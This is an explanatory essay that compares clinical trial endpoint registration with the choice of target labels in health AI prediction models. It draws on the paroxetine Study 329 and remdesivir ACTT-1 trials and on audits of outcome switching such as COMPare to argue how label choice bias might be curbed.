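# Pre-registering the target variable of health AI: what clinical trial endpoints teach about preventing inequitable proxies

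## What trial registration fixes, and what a target variable is

Developers trained a widely used American health care model to predict how much patients' care would cost, although its users wanted to know how ill the patients were. Would requiring the developers to declare the model's target publicly, before anyone had seen results, have stopped them?

Clinical trials already carry a duty of this kind. Since 2005, researchers who want to publish a trial in some leading medical journals have had to name its main outcome in a public database before the first patient enrols, and US law has imposed a similar duty since 2007. Whether the idea would work for health AI depends on what registration does for a trial and how closely a trial's outcome resembles the quantity a model learns to predict.

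### Trials, endpoints and registries

A randomised trial compares treatments by assigning participants to them by chance. This makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, so if their outcomes later differ by more than chance would likely produce, the treatment probably caused the difference. Researchers still have to decide which outcome to compare. A heart drug might lower blood pressure, prevent heart attacks, keep people out of hospital or lengthen their lives, and it might do one of these without the others. An endpoint is an outcome that researchers measure to judge the treatment, and the primary endpoint is the one on which they base their main conclusion.

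US regulations use the phrase "primary outcome measure" for the same thing. The federal rule, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (eCFR, 2016), defines it as the most important measure in the trial's protocol. Researchers usually also use it in the power calculation, which determines how many participants they need to detect an effect of a given size. Under the rule, a sponsor must give each primary outcome a name, a metric and a time of measurement. "Blood pressure" alone would be too vague. In *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) give "blood pressure at 12 months" as an example of a proper entry.

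One reason to fix the endpoint early is that testing more endpoints makes a false positive more likely. By the usual statistical convention, a test of a treatment that has no effect gives a false positive 5% of the time. If researchers test 20 independent endpoints, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real endpoints tend to be correlated, so the chance is usually lower, but a team that can pick its main endpoint after looking at the data still has a good chance of reporting a success when the treatment doesn't work. Outcome switching means reporting an endpoint other than the pre-specified one, or changing an endpoint's rank between primary and secondary, without disclosing the change.

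A trial's protocol and its registry entry make switching visible. The protocol describes in writing the trial's objectives, design and methods, and any dated, documented change to it after approval is a protocol amendment. The registry is a public database that holds a short, standard summary of each trial. Pre-registration means publishing a time-stamped statement of the plan before the results are known. Peat, Riley and colleagues (2014) point out in *Improving the Transparency of Prognosis Research* that a protocol has much more detail than a registry entry, particularly on design and planned analyses.

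### How registration became compulsory

Before 2007, US rules required sponsors to register trials of new drugs only for serious or life-threatening conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Clinical Trials Reporting and Publication* noted that even some of those trials were missing from the database.

Journals acted on trial registration before legislators did. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, including *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had registered it. The policy covered trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005. The committee's statement, *Clinical Trial Registration*, gave selective reporting as the reason. Researchers and editors preferred trials with large positive effects, and results that threatened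 financial interests were especially likely to stay hidden. An acceptable registry had to record definitions of the primary and secondary outcomes. At the time, the editors knew of only one registry that met all their conditions, ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs.

Two months before the deadline, De Angelis and colleagues reported that some drug companies were disclosing little when they registered trials, entering phrases such as "investigational drug" in the field for the drug's name. The editors responded by adopting a minimum set of 20 items from the World Health Organization (WHO), including the primary outcome, and warned that they would treat blank or uninformative fields as inadequate registration. The set has since grown to 24 items, according to the current rules in ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*.

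In *Public Law 110-85* (2007), the U.S. Congress then made registration a broad legal duty. It covers most controlled trials of drugs and devices, but not phase 1 drug trials (the first, small studies in people) or small feasibility studies of devices. In a summary of the law, the National Library of Medicine (2008) counts 25 registry elements, including primary and secondary outcomes. The law is slightly looser than the journals on timing, since it allows registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols.

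International rules on trial registration developed around the same time. In June 2007 the editors adopted WHO's definition of a trial and began to accept registration in any primary registry in WHO's network (ICMJE, *Clinical Trials Registration*). In 2008 the World Medical Association amended the Declaration of Helsinki, its statement of ethical principles for research on people, to require registration before recruitment. The declaration also obliges researchers to publish negative and inconclusive results (quoted in the EQUATOR Network's *Trial Registration*). In 2015 WHO asked for key outcomes to be reported within 12 months of a study's completion.

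All of this applies to studies in which researchers assign an intervention. ICMJE encourages registration of observational studies but does not require it, because the researchers do not control who receives which intervention. Most prediction models come from observational research, since developers usually build them from records that hospitals and insurers already hold. Peat and colleagues wanted research that predicts patients' outcomes to be registered routinely. They found that observational studies made up 21% of the studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov by 2012, but that fewer than 1% carried the index terms "prognosis" or "prognostic".

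### What a model learns to predict

In supervised learning, a developer gives a computer many past cases. Each case has features, such as age, diagnoses and test results, and a label, also called the target variable, which is the recorded quantity the model learns to predict. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model *f* until its outputs *f(x)* are close to the labels *y*, for example by minimising the average of (*y* − *f(x)*)². Minimising this squared error moves the outputs towards the mean label among patients with the same features, while minimising absolute error moves them towards the median. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) counts this choice of error measure among the value judgements hidden in technical settings. After training, the developer measures the model's accuracy on a test set, a group of cases kept out of training.

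The test set normally has the same kind of label as the training set. A model can therefore score very well on the test while being wrong about what its users care about.

The construct is what the developer wants the model to predict, such as a patient's need for care. No column in a hospital database records need for care, so the developer has to pick something the database does contain to stand in for it, called a proxy label. Chen and colleagues treat this choice as a separate step in building a model and describe several ways it goes wrong. Providers enter diagnosis codes to bill, and they sometimes have incentives to report too many or too few. A developer might label heart disease by searching clinical notes for certain phrases, but women can have different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome and receive care later as a result, so the labels may be skewed by sex.

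Their pneumonia example shows that an accurate label can still mislead. Hospitals treated asthmatic patients with pneumonia aggressively, those patients survived more often than others, and models trained on the records learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The deaths were recorded correctly, but the label was death under the care each patient received. A doctor deciding who needs urgent treatment has to know how much danger each patient is in before treatment.

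A gap between label and construct does not by itself treat groups unequally. Write *C* for the construct, *Y* for the label and *G* for the group a patient belongs to. Label choice bias arises when

E[*Y* | *C* = *c*, *G* = a] ≠ E[*Y* | *C* = *c*, *G* = b],

that is, when people with the same need have different labels on average depending on their group. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but the first runs up $8,000 a year in costs per person and the second, which has more trouble getting to a doctor, $5,000. A model that predicted cost without error would rank the first group higher, and a programme that admitted everyone above $7,000 would take the first group and turn away the second. Better algorithms and more data would not help, because the model is already right about cost. If both groups' costs understated their illness by the same amount, the ranking between them would survive.

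But cost is sometimes the right label. Chen and colleagues note that some developers want to find expensive patients to reduce spending, and for them cost is the construct itself. Whether a label is a proxy depends on what the prediction is for. The comparison with trials therefore has to cover the whole problem specification, meaning the choices of target, population, time horizon, measure of success and use that turn a practical aim into a prediction task. "Total cost over the next year" describes a label completely, but readers cannot judge whether it is sensible without knowing the intended use.

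### Endpoint and label side by side

| In a clinical trial | In a prediction model | Where the likeness weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Primary endpoint: the outcome that decides whether the treatment worked | Label: the recorded quantity the model learns to predict | An endpoint judges a treatment that already exists; a label also shapes the model |
| Protocol: objectives, design and methods | Problem specification: target, population, time horizon, measure of success and use | An ethics committee approves the protocol before recruitment; a developer may settle the specification alone, while working with the data |
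| Protocol amendment: a dated, documented change to the plan | Retraining on a new label | A new endpoint leaves the drug as it was; a new label produces a different model |
| Unblinding: researchers learn who received which treatment | Seeing model results: developers learn how well a model predicts each candidate label | Trial data usually accumulate after registration; a model's data usually exist beforehand |

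Because of the difference in the first row, the choice of label matters more than the choice of endpoint. A poor endpoint leads people to a wrong conclusion about a drug without changing the drug itself, but a poor label changes the product, because the model learns to predict that label.

The last row poses the biggest problem for copying the trial rules. In a trial, the registration date can precede the data. A developer who already has ten years of insurance claims could train models on five different labels in a day and then "pre-register" the one that looked best. For studies of existing datasets, Peat and colleagues propose registration before sampling or analysis begins. They also cite an objection from the epidemiologists Sørensen and Rothman that early registration does not prevent bias in choosing which analyses to pre-specify. Peat and colleagues reply that outsiders can at least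 examine how selective the chosen questions were. This is a serious concession for label choice, because choosing a bad target is itself a bias in what to pre-specify.

Researchers also disagree about how much of this work to settle early. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, whose view Peat and colleagues discuss, separates evaluation from discovery, more commonly called confirmatory and exploratory work. He holds that evaluation, where researchers get a single chance to test an intervention, needs tight rules, but that such rules harm discovery, where researchers follow ideas as they develop. Peat and colleagues think predictive research blurs the boundary, and they favour date-stamped plans that researchers can update as they go.

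### Four functions of the trial system

Registration is only part of the system that keeps clinical trials honest. Different institutions perform that system's four functions: commitment (fixing a choice), disclosure (publishing it), review (having others judge it) and consequence (penalising departures from it).

Registration by itself supplies the first two. Sponsors may amend their entries, which weakens the commitment, but under the eCFR rule every earlier version stays public, including any endpoint the sponsor later changed.

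Almost all review of a trial happens outside the registry. The National Institutes of Health, the parent body of the National Library of Medicine, may notify a sponsor of apparent errors, deficiencies or inconsistencies in a registry entry, and the sponsor then has 15 days to address them. This checks only the form of the entry, so a clearly worded endpoint of no importance to any patient could pass. A legal commentary on Mondaq observes that the US reporting mandates place no requirements on a trial's design or conduct. Ethics committees judge whether a study justifies its risks before recruitment starts, regulators decide whether a benefit on the chosen endpoint is enough for approval, and journals' peer reviewers assess the trial after it ends. The registry entry records only whether an ethics board has approved the study, and ICMJE does not accept ethics approval as a substitute for registration.

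Journals and regulators also enforce the rules. An editor can refuse to publish an unregistered trial, which matters a good deal to academics. Yet ICMJE explicitly makes authors, not editors, responsible for explaining discrepancies between the results in a registry and those in a paper. Under US law, violators can lose federal grant money and, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, be fined up to $10,000 a day. They can also be publicly shamed. The US Code, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, directs the head of the National Institutes of Health to post a notice on a trial's entry when the responsible party failed to register the trial's outcomes.

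Enforcement has been light. In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting rules had no results in the database, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. By July, the FDA's public *ClinicalTrials.gov* noncompliance page listed eight formal notices and no fines. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

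The FDA names three violations that can lead to such a notice: failing to register a trial, failing to submit required information, and knowingly submitting false or misleading information. Choosing a poor endpoint is not one of them. If the same rules applied to health AI, a developer could truthfully register next year's cost as the target of a model meant to find the sickest patients without violating them.

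## Switched and amended endpoints: the paroxetine and remdesivir trials

Trial rules leave the choice of endpoint largely to researchers and concentrate on holding them to it. In Study 329, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, the investigators based their published conclusion on outcomes missing from the protocol. In ACTT-1, which tested the antiviral drug remdesivir in people with COVID-19, the researchers replaced their primary endpoint a month after enrolment began. But they had not seen any results before the change, and they reported both endpoints.

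### What Study 329 set out to measure

SmithKline Beecham, a drug company that later merged into GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for Study 329 and ran it with a group of academic psychiatrists. Between April 1994 and March 1997, 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression. Each patient was randomly assigned to eight weeks of paroxetine (sold as Paxil or Seroxat), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was taking which treatment. The blind ended in October 1997.

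Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, went back to the original protocol, which named two primary outcomes. Both used the Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D), on which a higher score means worse depression. The first was the average change in score over the eight weeks, and the second was the proportion of patients who "responded", meaning that their score ended at 8 or below or fell by at least half. The six secondary outcomes were a depression subscale from a longer psychiatric interview (the K-SADS-L), an overall rating of improvement (the CGI), three questionnaires on independence, self-esteem and the effects of illness, and relapse during a follow-up period.

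The protocol also set the success standard at a 4-point difference on the HAM-D, which the planners considered large enough to matter to patients. They calculated that they needed 100 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. When recruitment went slowly, the researchers looked at how much scores varied among 189 patients. The scores varied less than expected, so the researchers lowered the recruitment target to 275 in total and recorded the change in a protocol amendment. They had not found out who was on which drug, so they could not have known whether a smaller trial would help or hurt paroxetine's chances.

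### How the outcomes changed

Paroxetine did not beat placebo by a statistically significant margin on any of the eight outcomes in the protocol. By the time GSK analysed the data, it had at least 19 more outcomes to choose from, which made 27 in all. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, counted the outcomes using internal documents that the company had to hand over in a lawsuit. Four of the 27 favoured paroxetine at the 5% level, all of them additions to the protocol's eight.

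The table uses their figures. The p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug had no effect.

| Outcome | Status in the protocol | Among the eight main results in the 2001 paper? | p value, paroxetine against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in HAM-D total | Primary | Yes | 0.13 |
| Response (HAM-D of 8 or below, or a fall of at least half) | Primary | Yes | 0.11 |
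| K-SADS-L depression subscale | Secondary | Yes | 0.07 |
| Average CGI score | Secondary | Yes | 0.09 |
| Independence questionnaire | Secondary | No | 0.15 |
| Self-esteem questionnaire | Secondary | No | 0.54 |
| Illness-effects questionnaire | Secondary | No | 0.46 |
| Relapse | Secondary | No | 0.24 |
| HAM-D of 8 or below ("remission") | Absent | Yes | 0.02 |
| HAM-D depressed mood item | Absent | Yes | 0.001 |
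| K-SADS-L depressed mood item | Absent | Yes | 0.05 |
| CGI score of 1 or 2 (much or very much improved) | Absent | Yes | 0.02 |

In its report on the trial, the company attributed the additions to an "analysis plan" it had drawn up about two months before the blind ended. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for documents from the time to support this but never received any. Jureidini and colleagues did find remission and the CGI cut-off in papers from April 1997, while the trial was still blind. They found no mention of the HAM-D mood item before the unblinding, and none of the K-SADS-L mood item until at least eight months after it. James McCafferty, a senior company scientist, later testified that the analysis had shown a strong trend and that "we were looking for corroborative evidence".

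*Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting* (McHenry and Jureidini, 2008) reports that a medical writer hired by the company prepared the first draft of the trial paper, which listed eight primary outcomes where the protocol had two. A company statistician objected that this would mislead readers. The team then replaced the word "primary" with "depression-related", which still hid which two were primary.

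*JAMA*, the first journal to receive the paper, rejected it in October 1999. One of its reviewers had noticed that the definitions of remission and response overlapped. The two are still different outcomes, since a patient whose score falls from 24 to 11 has responded without reaching remission. The next version dropped the word "remission" but kept the favourable remission figures where a reader would expect the response figures. A reviewer at the second journal then asked the team to state the primary outcomes. The team restored them but did not say in the text that paroxetine had failed on both.

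*Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (Keller, Ryan and colleagues, 2001) counted response, "i.e., primary outcome measure", among four outcomes on which paroxetine beat placebo, but the figures it gave next, 63.3% of patients on paroxetine against 46% on placebo, were for remission. The paper described the added outcomes as "declared a priori" and concluded that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective". A careful reader could have caught the problem, because the main results table gave the correct figures for both primary outcomes, but most readers never check a paper's tables against its methods section.

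### What the 2015 reanalysis found

Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial using the company's data and the original protocol. HAM-D scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points, well short of the 4 that the planners had considered meaningful. The protocol allowed comparisons between pairs of groups only if an overall test first showed a difference among the three. That test gave p = 0.20. The company's report and the 2001 paper had omitted it and compared each drug directly with placebo.

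Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that one of them was an expert witness for plaintiffs in paroxetine cases and that a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents. These ties gave the two reason to be unsympathetic to the company, but they are less of a concern for the efficacy results. The figures in the reanalysis matched the company's internal report throughout, so the dispute was over which outcomes counted.

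Assessing the harms required more judgement, partly because nobody had fixed the categories in advance. The protocol required adverse events to be coded but did not name a coding dictionary. The company's dictionary classified suicidal thoughts and self-harm as "emotional lability". Jureidini and colleagues read the case narratives in the company's report and found at least eight teenagers on paroxetine who had harmed themselves or reported new suicidal thoughts, compared with one on placebo. A health AI developer who trained a model on the coded field could not tell from the label "emotional lability" which patients were in danger.

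Jureidini and colleagues report that Keller and colleagues defended themselves in 2003 by saying they believed that paroxetine worked and that they had made a mistake in choosing the HAM-D to measure depression. A badly chosen primary endpoint can hide a real benefit. But Keller and colleagues made this argument after finding out which measures favoured the drug, so they could not use the same trial to show that those measures were better. A new trial with a different primary endpoint could have tested the idea. According to McHenry and Jureidini, paroxetine failed to beat placebo on the primary outcomes in all three of the company's trials for depression in young people, including Study 329.

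The company gave up seeking approval for this use, so the prospect of regulatory review did have some effect. But in August 2001 its sales representatives received a memo saying that the study showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescents. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawful promotion of the drug for adolescents, along with allegations that it had helped prepare a misleading article.

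In September 2025, the journal finally attached an expression of concern to the Study 329 paper, a notice warning readers that the paper is under review. Peter Doshi, a senior editor at *The BMJ*, called the notice "devoid of detail" in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In March 2026, a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking the paper's retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The journal's review was still open then.

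Of the four functions, Study 329 had commitment, since the protocol fixed the endpoints. It lacked disclosure, because outsiders could not compare the paper with the protocol until a lawsuit made the documents public. Peer reviewers noticed some of the problems but did not stop publication, and the consequences came more than a decade late.

### The arithmetic of switching

If an ineffective drug is tested on *k* independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or about 34% for the 8 outcomes in the Study 329 protocol and about 75% for the 27 that Jureidini and colleagues counted.

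A useless drug would produce 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 false positives on average, and Study 329 had four positive results. All four measured how depressed the same patients seemed at the end of the same eight weeks, and two of them came from the same scale, so they were not independent. They are therefore weaker evidence for paroxetine than four positives among independent outcomes, which a useless drug would match or exceed only about 4% of the time.

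Correlation between outcomes lowers the chance of getting at least one false positive, because there are fewer independent opportunities for one to occur. If 8 outcomes carried only as much independent information as 3, the chance would be about 14%, and if they were perfectly correlated it would be 5%. But the average number of false positives stays the same, so they tend to occur together. If the placebo group happened to contain a few more patients with persistent low mood, several measures could turn positive at once. The four positive results that McCafferty called corroborative evidence may all have come from the same chance difference between the groups.

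The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to correct for multiple tests, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 27 tests, a result needs a p value below about 0.0019, and of the four positive outcomes only the HAM-D mood item (0.001) would pass. But the company's report compared paroxetine with placebo on 28 variables, in two versions of the data that treated dropouts differently. With those 56 comparisons, the threshold falls to about 0.0009, and the mood item fails too. Whether paroxetine counts as effective on this measure therefore depends on how many tests one includes, and that number isn't settled without a plan fixed beforehand.

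Researchers can also switch an endpoint without changing its name. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of "bleeding". The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups (1 means no difference), ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p value from below 0.001 to 0.89. A registry entry that listed only "bleeding" would have been compatible with any of these results, from a large benefit to none.

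### An endpoint changed in the open

The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases began enrolling hospital patients in ACTT-1, the first Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial, on February 21, 2020. Doctors then knew little about how long the disease lasted. The original primary endpoint was each patient's condition on day 15, measured on an eight-category scale from living at home without limitations to death.

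Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues (2020), in *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19*, explain why the primary endpoint changed. Evidence from outside the trial suggested the illness could last longer than expected, and a measurement on a single day can easily miss a drug's benefit. If most patients are still in hospital on day 15, the two groups will look alike on that day even if one group goes home sooner. The new primary endpoint was the time to recovery within 28 days. Patients counted as recovered on the first day they were out of hospital, or still there but no longer needing oxygen or medical care.

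The trial's statisticians proposed the change on March 22, when 72 patients had enrolled. They did not know who was receiving remdesivir, and no interim results existed. The team finalised the amendment on April 2. Enrolment closed on April 19 with 1,062 patients, and an independent monitoring board reviewed the results by treatment group on April 27.

Patients on remdesivir recovered in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 on placebo. The drug would also have succeeded under the original endpoint, which the team kept as the key secondary outcome. On day 15, the odds of being in a better category were 1.5 times as high with remdesivir as with placebo (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.9).

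Critics still had reason to be suspicious at the time. The public registry did not show the change until April 16, less than two weeks before officials announced the result at the White House. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told *The Washington Post* that he thought the researchers had expected the drug to fail on the original endpoint and had picked one it could meet. He also considered the original endpoint more meaningful, because leaving hospital earlier is useful but not a breakthrough.

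The published dates and the day-15 result answer Nissen's first complaint fairly well. The new endpoint also had a statistical justification. Dodd, Follmann and colleagues (2020) found in simulations, reported in *Endpoints for randomized controlled clinical trials for COVID-19 treatments*, that the power of a fixed-day comparison depended heavily on choosing the right day, and that measuring time to recovery avoided this problem. Several of them worked for the institute that ran the trial, so they were partly defending their own decision, but anyone could check their reasoning.

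Nissen's second complaint is harder to dismiss. Deaths by day 29 were lower with remdesivir (11.4% against 15.2%), but the difference could have been due to chance. Later in 2020, the World Health Organization's much larger Solidarity trial found little or no effect on deaths among hospitalized patients. The ACTT-1 team changed its endpoint fairly, but people could still reasonably disagree about whether recovery time was the right endpoint.

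### What the rules now require

The main international standards come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the industry agree on technical guidance. Its statistical guideline, *E9* (1998), requires researchers to specify the primary variable in the protocol and explain why they chose it. "Redefinition of the primary variable after unblinding will almost always be unacceptable," it adds, because the resulting biases are hard to assess. *E9* also addresses whether the variable is a good choice, calling for evidence that it is a valid and reliable measure of a benefit that matters to patients.

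An addendum, *E9(R1)* (2019), requires researchers to define the estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect they want to estimate. It covers the treatment, the population, the endpoint, the summary statistic and the handling of events that interfere with the outcome. In ACTT-1, for example, patients who died could never recover, so the team had to decide how to count them in the analysis of recovery time. It counted them as still unrecovered on the last day of follow-up. If an unforeseen event of this kind occurs during a trial, then under the addendum researchers should discuss how their response changes both the analysis and the question it answers.

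*E6(R3)* (2025), the ICH guideline on running trials, also requires researchers to get an ethics committee's agreement before they put an amendment into effect, unless the change removes an immediate danger to participants or involves only administrative details. The Study 329 team amended its protocol for other reasons but never submitted the four added outcomes to an ethics board.

*SPIRIT 2025*, a checklist for trial protocols, calls for four details about each outcome: the variable measured, the form in which it is analysed (such as change from baseline), how patients' results are combined (such as an average or a proportion) and the time point. It also calls for a plan for telling others about important changes. A protocol entry written to this standard would have made it much harder to pass remission off as response. *CONSORT 2025*, a checklist for published papers, calls for the same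 four details and requires authors to disclose and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes they had not pre-specified.

Checklists are easy to ignore, and Prieto and colleagues estimate that about a third of trials have a discrepancy in the primary outcome. They caution that a discrepancy doesn't prove bias, since some changes are justified. To let readers judge, they want researchers who revise an analysis plan to report whether they already had access to results by treatment group.

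### Blinding as the condition for a fair amendment

The principle behind these rules is that a change is acceptable when the people making it cannot know whom it favours. The ACTT-1 statisticians could have been wrong about recovery time, but they had no way to steer the trial towards remdesivir. People who have seen the results may steer a trial unintentionally, because they can more easily think of good reasons for the endpoint that gave the answer they expected.

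Study 329 shows that proposing an outcome before the blind ends isn't enough to justify switching to it. Someone had suggested two of the four positive outcomes by then, and the change might have been defensible if the team had promoted one of them to primary, in writing, while still blind. Instead the list of proposed outcomes kept growing, and the team chose from it after the blind ended. A fair amendment has to narrow the options while everyone is still blind. A health AI developer who picked one of ten candidate labels after comparing the models' scores would be repeating the mistake, even if all ten had been publicly registered from the start.

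A developer building a model from existing records would have to arrange blinding, for instance by having a third party hold back the test data until the developer had settled on a label. The developer could still change the label in response to outside evidence, as the ACTT-1 team did with its endpoint.

The trial rule fits less well when a developer changes a label because it treats some patients unfairly. Suppose a developer learns that cost understates illness among people who have trouble getting to a doctor, and replaces it with a direct measure of health. The trial rule, applied literally, would forbid this change because the developer knows which patients it favours and is making it to help them. A workable version would hide the competing models' performance scores from the developer until the label was final, but let the developer see all the evidence on how well each label measures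 need in each group.

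## Audits of registered trials: how often endpoints still change

Anyone could check the ACTT-1 team's amendment, because the registry kept dated versions of the trial's entry. Several research groups have run the same check on thousands of other trials, comparing registered outcomes with published ones. Registration may have made it harder to present a failed trial as a success. But researchers still often change a trial's primary outcome, and they rarely mention the change in their papers.

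### Heart trials before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). They found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their trial before publishing the results.

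Registration is a plausible explanation for the difference in success rates. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't name a primary outcome, so those teams could have picked the headline result after seeing the data. And 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If those researchers had been free to make that their main result, the later success rate might have looked much like the earlier one. This finding is the most persuasive part of the study, but it shows only what the later teams could have done, and nobody knows how many of the earlier teams switched outcomes.

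A before-and-after comparison can't prove cause, because other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that later trials compared their treatments with more effective alternatives, since 60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones used a placebo. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI had also become more involved in running the trials.

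Later trials also used different kinds of endpoints. In the paper's list of trials, 10 of the 17 early successes were on surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure or artery width that stand in for the outcomes patients care about. Only four of the later trials used one. But excluding trials with surrogate endpoints, the success rate still falls from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the shift away from surrogates explains little of the drop.

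Timing is a bigger problem for the registration explanation. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 registered trials were first funded before then. Many of those teams probably registered after they had begun enrolling patients. Registration could still have discouraged them from switching endpoints once they saw the results, but it couldn't have committed them to an endpoint from the start.

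Large trials in general also tend not to find a significant benefit on their primary outcome. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) reports that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) did, so 8% is low even for large trials.

### COMPare: 67 trials and 58 letters

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) at Oxford looked directly for outcome switching in every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. They looked for a public protocol dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry if there wasn't one. They searched the paper and its appendices for every planned outcome and listed any new ones. If the trial's authors had disclosed a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

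The team found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). A single missing secondary outcome was enough to count, so this figure makes the problem look worse than it was. Authors correctly reported 74 of the 97 planned primary outcomes, and 13 trials (19%) left at least one out altogether. Reporting was worse for secondary outcomes, with 45% of the 818 planned left out. Authors also added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

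The last figure depends on a strict counting rule. One trial team had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years, and COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome, which gave 21 undeclared outcomes from two questionnaires. The team objected that this exaggerated the problem. That objection was reasonable as far as the total goes, but a team that measures something seven times and registers none of the time points can still choose which one to emphasise.

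For each of the 58 trials, the COMPare team sent the journal a short correction letter.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Trials with a public pre-trial protocol | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 (online only) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
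| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 3 | 20 | 16 |
| *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 19 | 20 | 0 |

*The New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes but rejected every letter from the COMPare team. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, but after an average of 150 days, which was probably too late for many readers. Only one of the 58 letters led to a formal correction of a trial's outcomes, in *The BMJ*. *Annals* corrected one paper's statement that the protocol was available on request, after the drug company Gilead told the team it was confidential.

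All five journals were on a public list of journals endorsing the CONSORT checklist, but *The New England Journal*'s editors wrote that they "do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They added that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. *JAMA*'s editors said that inaccurate registry entries were mainly a matter for the people running the registries.

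The editors of *Annals* made the most substantial defence, arguing that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones and that registry entries are often vague or out of date. Pre-specification, they wrote, "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT allows authors to change outcomes as long as they say so. The editors preferred to check papers against protocols, but outsiders couldn't repeat that check because none of the five *Annals* trials had a public pre-trial protocol. In April 2016 the journal began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

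Some disputes were about wording. *The New England Journal* told journalists that COMPare had made six errors about a hepatitis C trial. One alleged error concerned a registered outcome, the level of virus four weeks after treatment ended. The editors pointed to a figure in the paper for week four, but that was the fourth week of treatment. Goldacre and colleagues concluded that the editors were wrong on all six points. They were a party to the dispute, but they had published their coding sheets for every trial, and feedback from outsiders identified only two errors among 756 discrepancies.

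In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed the replies of the 20 trial teams that responded to the published letters. Nearly all contained mistakes about the reporting rules. Some researchers asked readers to trust them, and others said that a discrepancy didn't matter if it left the main conclusion unchanged. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for stubborn high blood pressure, argued that it had listed all its endpoints before anyone unblinded the data. If so, the results could not have influenced the changes, just as in ACTT-1. But the paper had not disclosed the changes, so its readers could not judge that defence.

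### Changes visible only in the version history

Comparing a paper with its registry entry can miss a changed outcome, because researchers can edit the entry until the two agree. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines earlier versions of the entries for 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017. In 23% of the trials, researchers had changed the registered primary outcome after the trial began. In 36 trials, they added, dropped, promoted or demoted a primary outcome in the registry after publishing the results.

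The team then compared a random sample of 292 trials with their papers. In 120 (41%), the primary outcome in the paper differed from the latest registry entry. In another 41 (14%), the paper matched the latest entry, but researchers had changed the entry since the trial started. Altogether, 161 trials (55%) had some change, and only two of their papers mentioned it. One explained that the new outcome was a more sensitive and direct measurement.

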